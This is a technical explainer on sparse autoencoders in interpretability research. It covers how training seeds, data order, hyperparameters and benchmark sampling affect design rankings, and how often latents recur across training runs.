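# How seeds, samples and hyperparameters affect rankings of sparse dictionaries

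## What is a sparse dictionary, and where does chance enter its score?

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions learned from the activations inside a neural network. Any one activation can be closely approximated by adding up a few of these directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, use sparse dictionaries to split a network's activity into pieces that a person can name. They usually learn a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is itself a small neural network. There are now many SAE designs, and researchers choose between them largely by benchmark scores. Any score depends partly on the design and partly on chance, because training starts from random numbers and most benchmarks use random samples. A ranking of designs is therefore useful only where the design affects scores more than chance does.

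### What an SAE computes

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers, called the activation, which every layer then updates. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries, and reading them one at a time reveals little. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the common explanation. Single neurons respond in unrelated contexts, which researchers call polysemanticity. The suspected cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. If so, the meaningful units are directions, and researchers don't know in advance which ones.

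An SAE looks for them without any labels. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each nonzero number by its own direction and adds everything up to give the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. A latent is one entry of $f(x)$ with its encoder and decoder vectors. There are commonly tens of thousands of latents, far more than the entries in $x$. This report follows *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) in using "latent" here and keeping "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents, since the two need not coincide.

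Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write its general form, leaving aside some optional extra terms, as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

Here the first term is the reconstruction error and $S$ is a penalty on using many latents. Reducing one tends to increase the other, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The usual measure of the resulting sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

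Researchers hope that sparse directions will be interpretable, and that people can then use them to trace a model's computations or steer its behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues also mention detecting hallucinations and deception. But this loss does not measure interpretability, so a low loss guarantees none of these. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that an infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly, with a separate latent for each, without explaining anything.

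### The designs that compete

Most designs differ in the function $\sigma$, the penalty $S$, or both. The oldest design still in use uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent activations. This penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it shrinks them and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

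TopK, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI brought to language models, drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, so the researcher sets L0 directly. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold. They estimate this threshold from a number of batches, so it too depends slightly on which data were sampled.

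JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent stays at zero, and directly penalises the number of active latents. Its L0 is hard to set in advance, so researchers train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and take the one whose L0 is nearest the target. Bussmann and colleagues criticise this practice because it had led to comparisons between SAEs of clearly different sparsity.

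The Matryoshka design changes the reconstruction term instead. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the activation from the first $m_1$ latents alone, then from the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary, and add up the errors. They do this to prevent absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found that a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a latent for that name alone. One version of the design draws the sizes $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ at random for each batch, which adds a source of chance that the other designs lack.

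### What the benchmarks measure

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model to mark an SAE against, so benchmarks rely on substitutes. The standard collection is SAEBench. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs, of the five designs above and two others, and scored them on eight metrics. The ones that matter most for ranking are these:

- Reconstruction. Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Loss recovered puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ inside the language model and measures how well the model still predicts the next token, on a scale where 0 is the result of zeroing the activation and 1 is the untouched model.
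- Sparse probing. The benchmark finds the $k$ latents that best separate texts with some known property, such as being in French, from texts without it, and trains a simple classifier (a probe) on those latents alone. The score is the probe's accuracy, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets.
- sae-probes. This larger version of the same test, based on Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, uses 113 datasets and tunes each probe by cross-validation, that is, by trying settings on held-out parts of the training data.
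- Automated interpretation, or autointerp. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of it. A judging model then gets only the description and has to pick out which new passages activate the latent.
- RAVEL. The test alters latents in order to change one fact about an entity and no other, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives the language as French. The "disentangle" score is the mean of two others, one for the change that should happen (cause) and one for the changes that should not (isolation).
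- Spurious correlation removal (SCR). A probe learns to recognise professions from skewed data in which, say, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The benchmark zeroes the latents most tied to gender and records how much of the probe's lost accuracy comes back, with a probe trained directly on the intended label as full marks.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Each class in a set, such as five professions, gets a probe. Zeroing the latents most important to one class should damage that class's probe and spare the rest, and the score is the difference in damage.

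### One score from start to finish

Karvonen and colleagues published an autointerp score of 0.828 for a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE comes from Gemma Scope, the open collection that Lieberum and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind.

The team filled the decoder with random numbers, scaled each latent's direction to length one, and copied the transposed result into the encoder. The biases all started at zero and the thresholds at 0.001, so one set of random numbers determined where all 16,384 latents started.

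The data brought in more chance. The SAE trained on activations from 4 billion tokens, a sample from a much larger supply of text. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, on the guess, which they had not checked, that a perfect shuffle would gain little. Several training jobs drew on a shared buffer, and because some jobs ran faster than others they did not all get the same data, or get it in the same order. For the SAEs that they trained themselves, Karvonen and colleagues were stricter: every SAE received identical data in an identical order. This is fairer within their collection, but the whole collection then rests on one ordering, and another ordering might have suited a different design. Initial weights, data order and data sample together produce training noise, the differences between runs of one and the same variant. (A variant is whatever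 someone is ranking, be it an architecture or a single setting.)

Hyperparameters are the settings that a researcher chooses before training, often fairly arbitrarily. A chart could label two groups' dictionaries "JumpReLU" even though the groups used different settings. Lieberum and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00007 and batches of 4,096 activations. Karvonen and colleagues used 0.0003 and 2,048, and trained on 500 million tokens, an eighth as many.

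The score also depends on which SAE is chosen to represent the design. Gemma Scope offers several SAEs with different sparsity at each place in the model, and the one scored here has an L0 of about 125. When training stops matters too. Karvonen and colleagues scored checkpoints (copies saved during training) and found that many metrics had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and rose slowly after that. A slightly earlier checkpoint would have been a defensible choice and would have scored slightly differently.

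Scoring then adds its own random draws. The benchmark takes 2 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and cuts them into passages of 128 tokens. It picks 1,000 latents at random, about 6% of this dictionary, from those that are not dead. A dead latent never activates, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. Because the benchmark excludes dead latents, they don't lower an SAE's score. For each latent, the model that writes the description receives the passages with the strongest activations and some others from a weighted draw. The test uses just 14 passages: ten random ones, two of the strongest and two from the weighted draw.

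The judge is GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. A different judge might describe the same latent better or worse, and the same judge can word its description differently on a second attempt. The score of 0.828 therefore depends on the judge as well as the SAE.

Autointerp trains no probe, but most of the other metrics do, which adds another source of randomness. Sparse probing samples 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts per task. SCR and TPP fit their probes in small batches of 16, and RAVEL trains a mask to select the latents it will alter. SCR and TPP also require a choice of how many latents to zero. Karvonen and colleagues present their main results at 20, whereas Chanin (2026) treats 10 as the standard setting in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench.

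Scoring noise is all the variation that arises after training, with the SAE held fixed. Karvonen and colleagues required their metrics to be "deterministic and reproducible", and a fixed seed (the number that starts a random generator) makes the benchmark's own draws repeatable, but it doesn't make them representative. Chanin scored this SAE again with five different seeds and got a mean of 0.820. Because the SAE was the same throughout, the gap of 0.008 must come from the scoring rather than from initial weights or training data. The runs may have used different latents or passages, received different answers from the judge, or differed slightly in set-up. Measuring training noise would require training the SAE again.

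### Putting numbers on the variation

This field relies mainly on three statistics: the mean, the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation (CV). Suppose a researcher scores variant A four times and gets 0.81, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.83. The mean is 0.82. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean. To calculate it, the researcher squares the four distances, adds them (0.0002), divides by one less than the number of scores, and takes the square root, which gives about 0.008. The CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 1%. It allows comparison between metrics on different scales, but it becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. The same standard deviation of 0.008 on a metric with a mean of 0.04 would give a CV of 20%.

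Now suppose that variants A, B, C and D score 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.85 with one seed, and 0.83, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.84 with another. Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, compares the two orders and ignores the sizes of the gaps. It is 1 when the orders agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. With $d$ for the change in a variant's rank and $n$ for the number of variants,

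$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6$$

D has lost first place to C, although no score moved by more than 0.01, which is little more than one standard deviation. Whether a CV of 1% is precise enough to rank the variants depends on how far apart their scores are, and variants of one design often have very similar scores.

Saying that SAEs "depend on the seed" can mean that two runs of a variant learn different latents or that they receive different scores. Seeds do change the latents, and Chanin cites an estimate that only about 30% recur from one run to another. That does not settle whether the scores differ. Loss recovered, for instance, is averaged over 3,200 passages without regard to which latents produced the reconstruction, so two dictionaries with little in common could tie on it. Conversely, the Gemma Scope SAE received different autointerp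 scores when it was scored twice, even though its latents were identical. Someone who wants to base an argument on one particular latent needs to know whether different runs learn the same latents, regardless of how the variants rank.

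## How many latents do two training runs share?

The order of an SAE's latents has no meaning, so latent 500 in one run has no special connection with latent 500 in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) illustrates this with a copy of a trained SAE that has the same latents in a different order. Each encoder vector stays paired with its decoder vector, so the copy computes exactly the same function, but a comparison by position would find almost nothing in common. Researchers therefore match latents by similarity before counting the shared ones.

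### Two ways to match latents

Similarity here nearly always means cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Most studies compare decoder vectors.

The simpler method is maximum cosine similarity. For each latent in run A, it searches the whole of run B for the most similar latent, and several latents in A may end up with the same partner. Hungarian matching, which takes its name from the algorithm that computes it, gives every latent in A a different partner in B. Out of all the possible one-to-one pairings $\pi$, it picks the one with the highest total similarity:

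$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\big(a_i,\, b_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Suppose that each run has three latents, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Maximum cosine matches both A1 and A2 to B1, and A3 to B3. The mean similarity is 0.89, and all three latents have a partner above 0.7. Hungarian matching can use each B latent only once, so it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because their similarities add up to 0.96 + 0.60 = 1.56. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 would give only 0.28 + 0.80 = 1.08. The mean drops to 0.82, and only two of the three latents have a partner above 0.7.

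Maximum cosine also depends on which run the search starts from. Starting from run B, the best partner for B2 is A2 at 0.60, so the mean is again 0.82 and two of the three latents pass. Such discrepancies arise when one run uses two similar latents where the other uses one.

In real dictionaries, the differences between the matching methods are small. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched latents hardly changed when they replaced Hungarian matching with maximum cosine. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replaced maximum cosine with Hungarian matching, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%. Maximum cosine also needs far less compute. Paulo and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, reported in an early blog post that Hungarian matching took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory for SAEs with 131,000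 latents.

The ranking of designs can depend more on which property of the latents is compared than on how the latents are matched. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several designs on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and matched latents first by decoder direction and then by the images that activated them. The ranking on each measure was the same either way, but it differed between measures. With the decoder matching, a design called MP-SAE scored higher than ReLU on the similarity of decoder directions (0.694 to 0.525) but lower on the correlation between the activations of matched latents (0.276 to 0.417), so two latents can point in similar directions and still fire on different inputs.

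### From matched pairs to a score

The most direct summary is the mean similarity of the matched pairs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $n$ latents each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

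With more than two runs, the score is the average over all pairs of runs. Taking the absolute value counts opposite directions as a match. This is lenient, because latent activations in the usual designs are never negative, so latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

Song and colleagues obtained a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, and they present this as evidence that high consistency is attainable. PW-MCC is the mean similarity of matched pairs of latents, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that the runs shared 80% of their latents. A mean of 0.69, for example, could come from 60% of pairs with a similarity of 0.95 and the rest with 0.30, or from every pair with a similarity of 0.69. In the first case 60% of pairs would reach 0.7, and in the second none would.

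Counting the pairs above a threshold separates these two cases, but it requires choosing the threshold. The usual 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is not especially close. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) arrived at it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* while moving latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE into a smaller one. Latents whose best match in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so they probably added new information. Those above it tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. The same team used a threshold of 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. The 0.7 threshold is therefore a convention that suited one model and may not suit another.

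Paulo and Belrose apply a stricter rule. They compute one Hungarian matching from the encoder vectors and another from the decoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7. The encoder vector largely determines when a latent fires and the decoder vector determines what it contributes, so a latent that passes resembles its partner in both respects. They chose 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the latents on which the two matchings disagreed. The similarities also fell into a high cluster and a low one, so a cut-off is less arbitrary than it would be on a smooth distribution.

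Papers differ in how they use these words. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three numbers for each pair of runs: the mean maximum cosine, the fraction of latents with a maximum above 0.7, and the fraction that passes the strict rule. The second is always at least as high as the third, so a percentage of "shared" latents means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

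### What chance alone would score

Two dictionaries of random vectors do not score zero. Any two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine that typically lies within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero. But matching picks the best of many candidates. The best of $n$ random candidates has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

and this standard approximation runs a little high. For 16,384 latents in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 it gives 0.16. In a model with 128 dimensions it gives 0.39. A mean similarity of 0.4 would thus be far above chance in the first case and about equal to chance in the second.

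A null is the value a measure takes by chance, and it must be computed with the same measure on dictionaries of the same size. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses the mean Hungarian similarity between two random Gaussian dictionaries. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) uses a null that is much easier to beat. It compares a similarity of 0.724 for matched partners with 0.034 for partners drawn at random. Only the matched partners were chosen by searching for the most similar decoder vector, so the difference between the two values overstates the margin over chance.

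The share of latents that would have a partner above 0.7 by chance depends mostly on the dimension. In 768 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so random latents essentially never reach it. In 8 dimensions with 16 latents, the size of one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, more than 40% of random latents would have a partner above 0.7 in absolute value.

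SAEs usually start with the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, so the encoder and decoder matchings between two untrained SAEs would agree on every latent. Agreement between the matchings is therefore not evidence of shared latents by itself, and only the strict rule's similarity threshold excludes chance matches. This weakens a looser count that EleutherAI also tried, which requires the same partner in both matchings but ignores similarity. Even so, more than 30% of latents failed the looser test in SAEs with 131,000 latents.

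*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) shows why the similarity between decoders should be compared with a null. In training runs with limited compute, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in what the latents did lagged behind. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that two runs have found the same latents. The ICML conference site lists the same abstract under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two entries almost certainly describe one study and should not count as separate evidence.

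A related ICML entry, Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, supports the same conclusion. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the mean maximum cosine between TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73. Liu reports that this is 2.44 times the null, so the null is about 0.30. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024 dimensions, the ratio was between 4.3 and 4.7. These ratios are hard to compare because the small model's ratio could be at most 3.3, even for two identical dictionaries.

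Liu also found an artefact that a random null does not detect. Resampling, which restarts dead latents during training, raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, before it fell below that of runs without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure and not to anything the SAEs had learned.

### Nine runs on Pythia-160M

In the most cited measurement, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP (a feedforward block) in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Under the strict rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents.

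That number is less exact than it looks. EleutherAI's earlier post reported 53% for what appears to be the same set-up, and the paper does not explain the change. The version published at ICLR 2026 keeps the figures from the first preprint (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) but drops the sentence saying that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with other seeds and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. The chance must therefore vary widely between latents, with some recurring in almost every run and others in hardly any. As they added seeds, the unmatched share fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.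 They take this to mean that some latents will never have a counterpart, at least among a small number of runs.

Latents that fired most often tended to recur in all eight other runs, and the rarest tended to recur in none, although the relationship was not steady. When Paulo and Belrose ran automated interpretation on the latents, those that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but some unmatched ones also scored well. One unmatched latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was 86.5% accurate. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on stray characters inside words, so someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first latent.

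The team also varied the training settings. The overlap between seeds fell when they widened the dictionary or raised $k$, and rose with longer training. It was fairly constant across the middle layers of the model and lower in the early layers and the last one.

The 30% figure that later papers quote comes from an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study. The figure holds for that SAE, but its cause is hard to isolate because the model was about fifty times larger than in the Pythia runs, the dictionary was four times wider and the training text came from another source. Paulo and Belrose observe that SAEs trained on smaller models tended to share more latents, but their comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary width.

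### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Nine runs are enough to show that latents differ in repeatability, but too few to measure the repeatability of any one latent. Each latent can be compared with only eight other runs, so the standard error on its recurrence rate can be as high as 0.18. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, using 1 billion tokens in the same order. This gives 95 comparisons for each latent and lowers the largest standard error to 0.05.

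They pick one run as the anchor. The reappearance probability of latent $i$ in that run is the fraction of the $N = 95$ other runs that contain a similar latent:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder vector in the anchor, $e_j^{(k)}$ runs over the decoder vectors of run $k$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A latent is stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, meaning the condition holds in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning it holds in at most four.

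The average of $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75, so a typical pair of these runs shared around three quarters of its latents, compared with 42% for Paulo and Belrose. The two results are compatible because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders, let several latents have the same partner, and studied a narrower dictionary at a different place in a different model. Their data also confirm the split implied by the Pythia runs, in which many latents nearly always recur and a smaller group almost never does.

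They repeated the measurement for other designs on the same layer with the same number of latents. One of these designs, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
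| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among TopK SAEs, a larger $k$ improves reconstruction but makes latents less repeatable, as Paulo and Belrose found earlier. TopK and BatchTopK give practically identical results. The ReLU SAEs are by far the most repeatable but reconstruct worse than TopK at similar L0. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

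The trade-off has exceptions. JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 explains the same amount of variance as TopK at 80, with about a third as many unstable latents. ReLU at 91 comes within 0.006 of TopK at 32 in explained variance, and only 0.6% of its latents are unstable, compared with 5.3% for TopK, but it needs almost three times as many active latents. Stricter matching thresholds lowered the stable share for every design but did not change the designs' ranking.

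Small differences in this table deserve little weight. The table lists TopK with $k = 64$ as 9.8% unstable and 52.2% stable, but elsewhere in the same paper Gerasimov and colleagues give 8.0% and 44.7% for TopK on the same layer at the same width. A gap of two or three points between designs could easily come from details of the set-up, but the gap between ReLU and TopK is too large for that.

Longer training makes runs agree more, but only up to a point. As training length increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell quickly at first and then flattened out near 8%. Training for ten times the usual length lowered it by only about two percentage points. The stable share kept rising, but increasingly slowly. These results give little evidence that the remaining disagreement is due only to unfinished training.

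The effect of width varies more than the Pythia results suggested. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose slightly at layer 10, from 3.1% to 4.0%. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%. In Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model than either, the unstable share never exceeded 4.2% at any layer or width they tried. Wider dictionaries and larger models therefore do not always have less repeatable latents.

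They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a control that a comparison with random vectors can't replace. The share of stable latents fell sharply, so the agreement between ordinary runs depends on what GPT-2 has learned, not only on the SAE training procedure. Automated interpretation still gave high scores to latents from the random network, so a plausible description doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another run.

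### Why earlier studies found near-complete agreement

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 and reported that different seeds led to similar latents. Their seed changed the training data as well as the initial weights, which should have made agreement less likely. Paulo and Belrose put the overlap in this early work, and in that of Leask and colleagues, at more than 90%. They suggest that their own figures were much lower because their SAEs were larger and used TopK instead of ReLU with an L1 penalty.

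Two studies support the second reason well. Paulo and Belrose trained several designs on GPT-2 themselves and found that latents overlapped more between runs with an L1 penalty than with TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in their own runs, where the ReLU SAEs had hardly any unstable latents.

Dictionary size explains less, at least for Braun and colleagues. Their dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 were still alive at the end of training in the layer 6 SAE they examined most closely. Paulo and Belrose used 36 latents per dimension, or about 27,600 for GPT-2, so Braun and colleagues' dictionaries were not meaningfully smaller. Braun and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, maximum cosine similarity on decoder vectors alone, which lets several latents match the same partner. However, the checks on matching methods suggest that reusing partners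 makes little difference.

Braun and colleagues found an exception to this agreement in 2024. They also trained SAEs only to preserve the language model's output, not to reconstruct the activation, and those SAEs learned quite different latents from one seed to the next. When the training also rewarded accurate activations in later layers, the latents again agreed across seeds. Repeatability evidently depends on what an SAE is trained to do as well as on the function that makes it sparse.

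ReLU SAEs are not always more repeatable than other designs. On CLIP, they had lower decoder similarity than MP-SAE. Song and colleagues built synthetic data from a known dictionary of 16 directions and measured how well each design recovered them. TopK scored 0.97 and the standard SAE 0.63, but TopK's $k$ was set to the correct number of active directions, which is unknown for a real language model. The high agreement of ReLU SAEs is well established for GPT-2, but it may not hold for other kinds of data.

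### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

All these comparisons depend on the runs having started from different random seeds. Many researchers can't afford to train their own SAEs, so they compare published ones, often from Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed.

Sharing a seed can inflate matches. If two SAEs have the same width and sit at neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, the same seed gives latent 500 the same initial direction in both. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so training is likely to push the two copies of latent 500 in similar directions. They may then end up close together only because they started together. A latent that dies early may hardly move from its starting point in either SAE, so its two copies would match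 almost perfectly without having learned anything. The random dictionaries used as a null have no common starting point, so this kind of agreement would look like a genuine result.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used Hungarian matching in 2024 to pair latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, with good results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed, although they did not retrain the SAEs to check. In principle, this would be simple to test by retraining the SAE for one of the two layers from a new seed and counting how many matches remain. The 96 GPT-2 runs do not have this problem because each had its own seed.

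## Why do training runs find different latents, and does the difference matter?

Two runs could find different latents because training got stuck in different local optima, in which case better optimisation would help. They could also differ because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, so that even perfect training could produce any of them. Or the latents that fail to recur could be noise, directions that one SAE learned by chance and hardly uses, and researchers could simply ignore them.

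### Training that gets stuck

The loss of an SAE is not convex. It has many local optima, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, and the initial weights influence which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to these optima, although they had expected different optima to share more latents.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example of how training can get stuck. Suppose a network has two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together, and an SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. The best solution gives each feature its own latent and has no error. But one latent could instead fire on both features and output (½, ½) each time, while the other is dead, meaning it never fires. The squared error is then ½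 for each feature, but the gradient is zero because (½, ½) is the best single output for both features and the dead latent gets no training signal. Restarting dead latents is one way to escape this solution.

A limited encoder can also make training runs find different latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic activations from 4,096 known directions and trained SAEs of that width with different seeds. With an ordinary one-step encoder, the matched decoder vectors of two runs had a mean similarity of 0.933. Of the latents active in either run on a given input, 49% were active in both. An encoder that refines its output over five steps raised these figures to 0.999 and 99.7%, so the earlier disagreement came mostly from the one-step encoder failing to find the data's single correct solution.

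On activations from Pythia-160M, the same change had the opposite effect. The reconstruction error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, the lowest of the four designs, but decoder similarity also fell, from 0.858 to 0.797. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. The result would fit about as well if real activations have no single best dictionary, and a more flexible encoder has more ways to reach a low error. Training for longer can't show which explanation is right, because we would expect the unstable share to level off, as it did near 8% in GPT-2, whether runs get stuck or several dictionaries are equally good.

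### When only one dictionary fits

A model is identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. No SAE is identifiable in the strictest sense, because the order of its latents is arbitrary. Where activations can be negative, as in some of Nelson and colleagues' SAEs, reversing a latent's direction and the sign of its activation changes nothing either. They therefore ask for identifiability up to order and sign. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data, with decoders $D$ and $D'$ and latent activations $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$. There must be a matrix $\Pi$ that only reorders latents and flips signs, such that

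$$\lVert D - D'\Pi^{\top} \rVert \le \epsilon_D \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \epsilon_z$$

for small $\epsilon_D$ and $\epsilon_z$ and practically every input $x$. This definition concerns agreement between runs. Two runs could agree perfectly on a dictionary that the language model itself does not use.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs will agree in this sense if both meet six conditions:

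- Near-independence. For any two inputs, the decoder vectors of all the latents active on either one must be nearly independent. Formally, $\lVert Dz \rVert^2$ must lie between $(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$ and $(1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$ for every combination $z$ of those latents, with $\delta$ below 1.
- Separate occurrence. For every latent, some pair of inputs must have that latent and no other in common, and no two latents may always fire together.
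- Accurate reconstruction. The error must stay below a fixed bound on every input.
- Varied activations. While a given set of latents is active, their activations must vary independently enough to fill a region with some volume. Activations that always kept the same proportions would fail.
- Bounded data. No activation vector may be longer than some fixed length.
- Best fit. Given which latents are active, their activations must be the ones that minimise the squared error.

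Nelson and colleagues corrected the condition on varied activations after translating their proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They found that their original assumption was too weak because it did not ensure that enough varied inputs would also share one set of active latents in the other SAE.

Real SAEs are far too inaccurate for the theorem to apply. For $k = 40$, the value used on Pythia, the error bound is less than 1% of the input's length, but the trained SAEs were typically off by about 40%.

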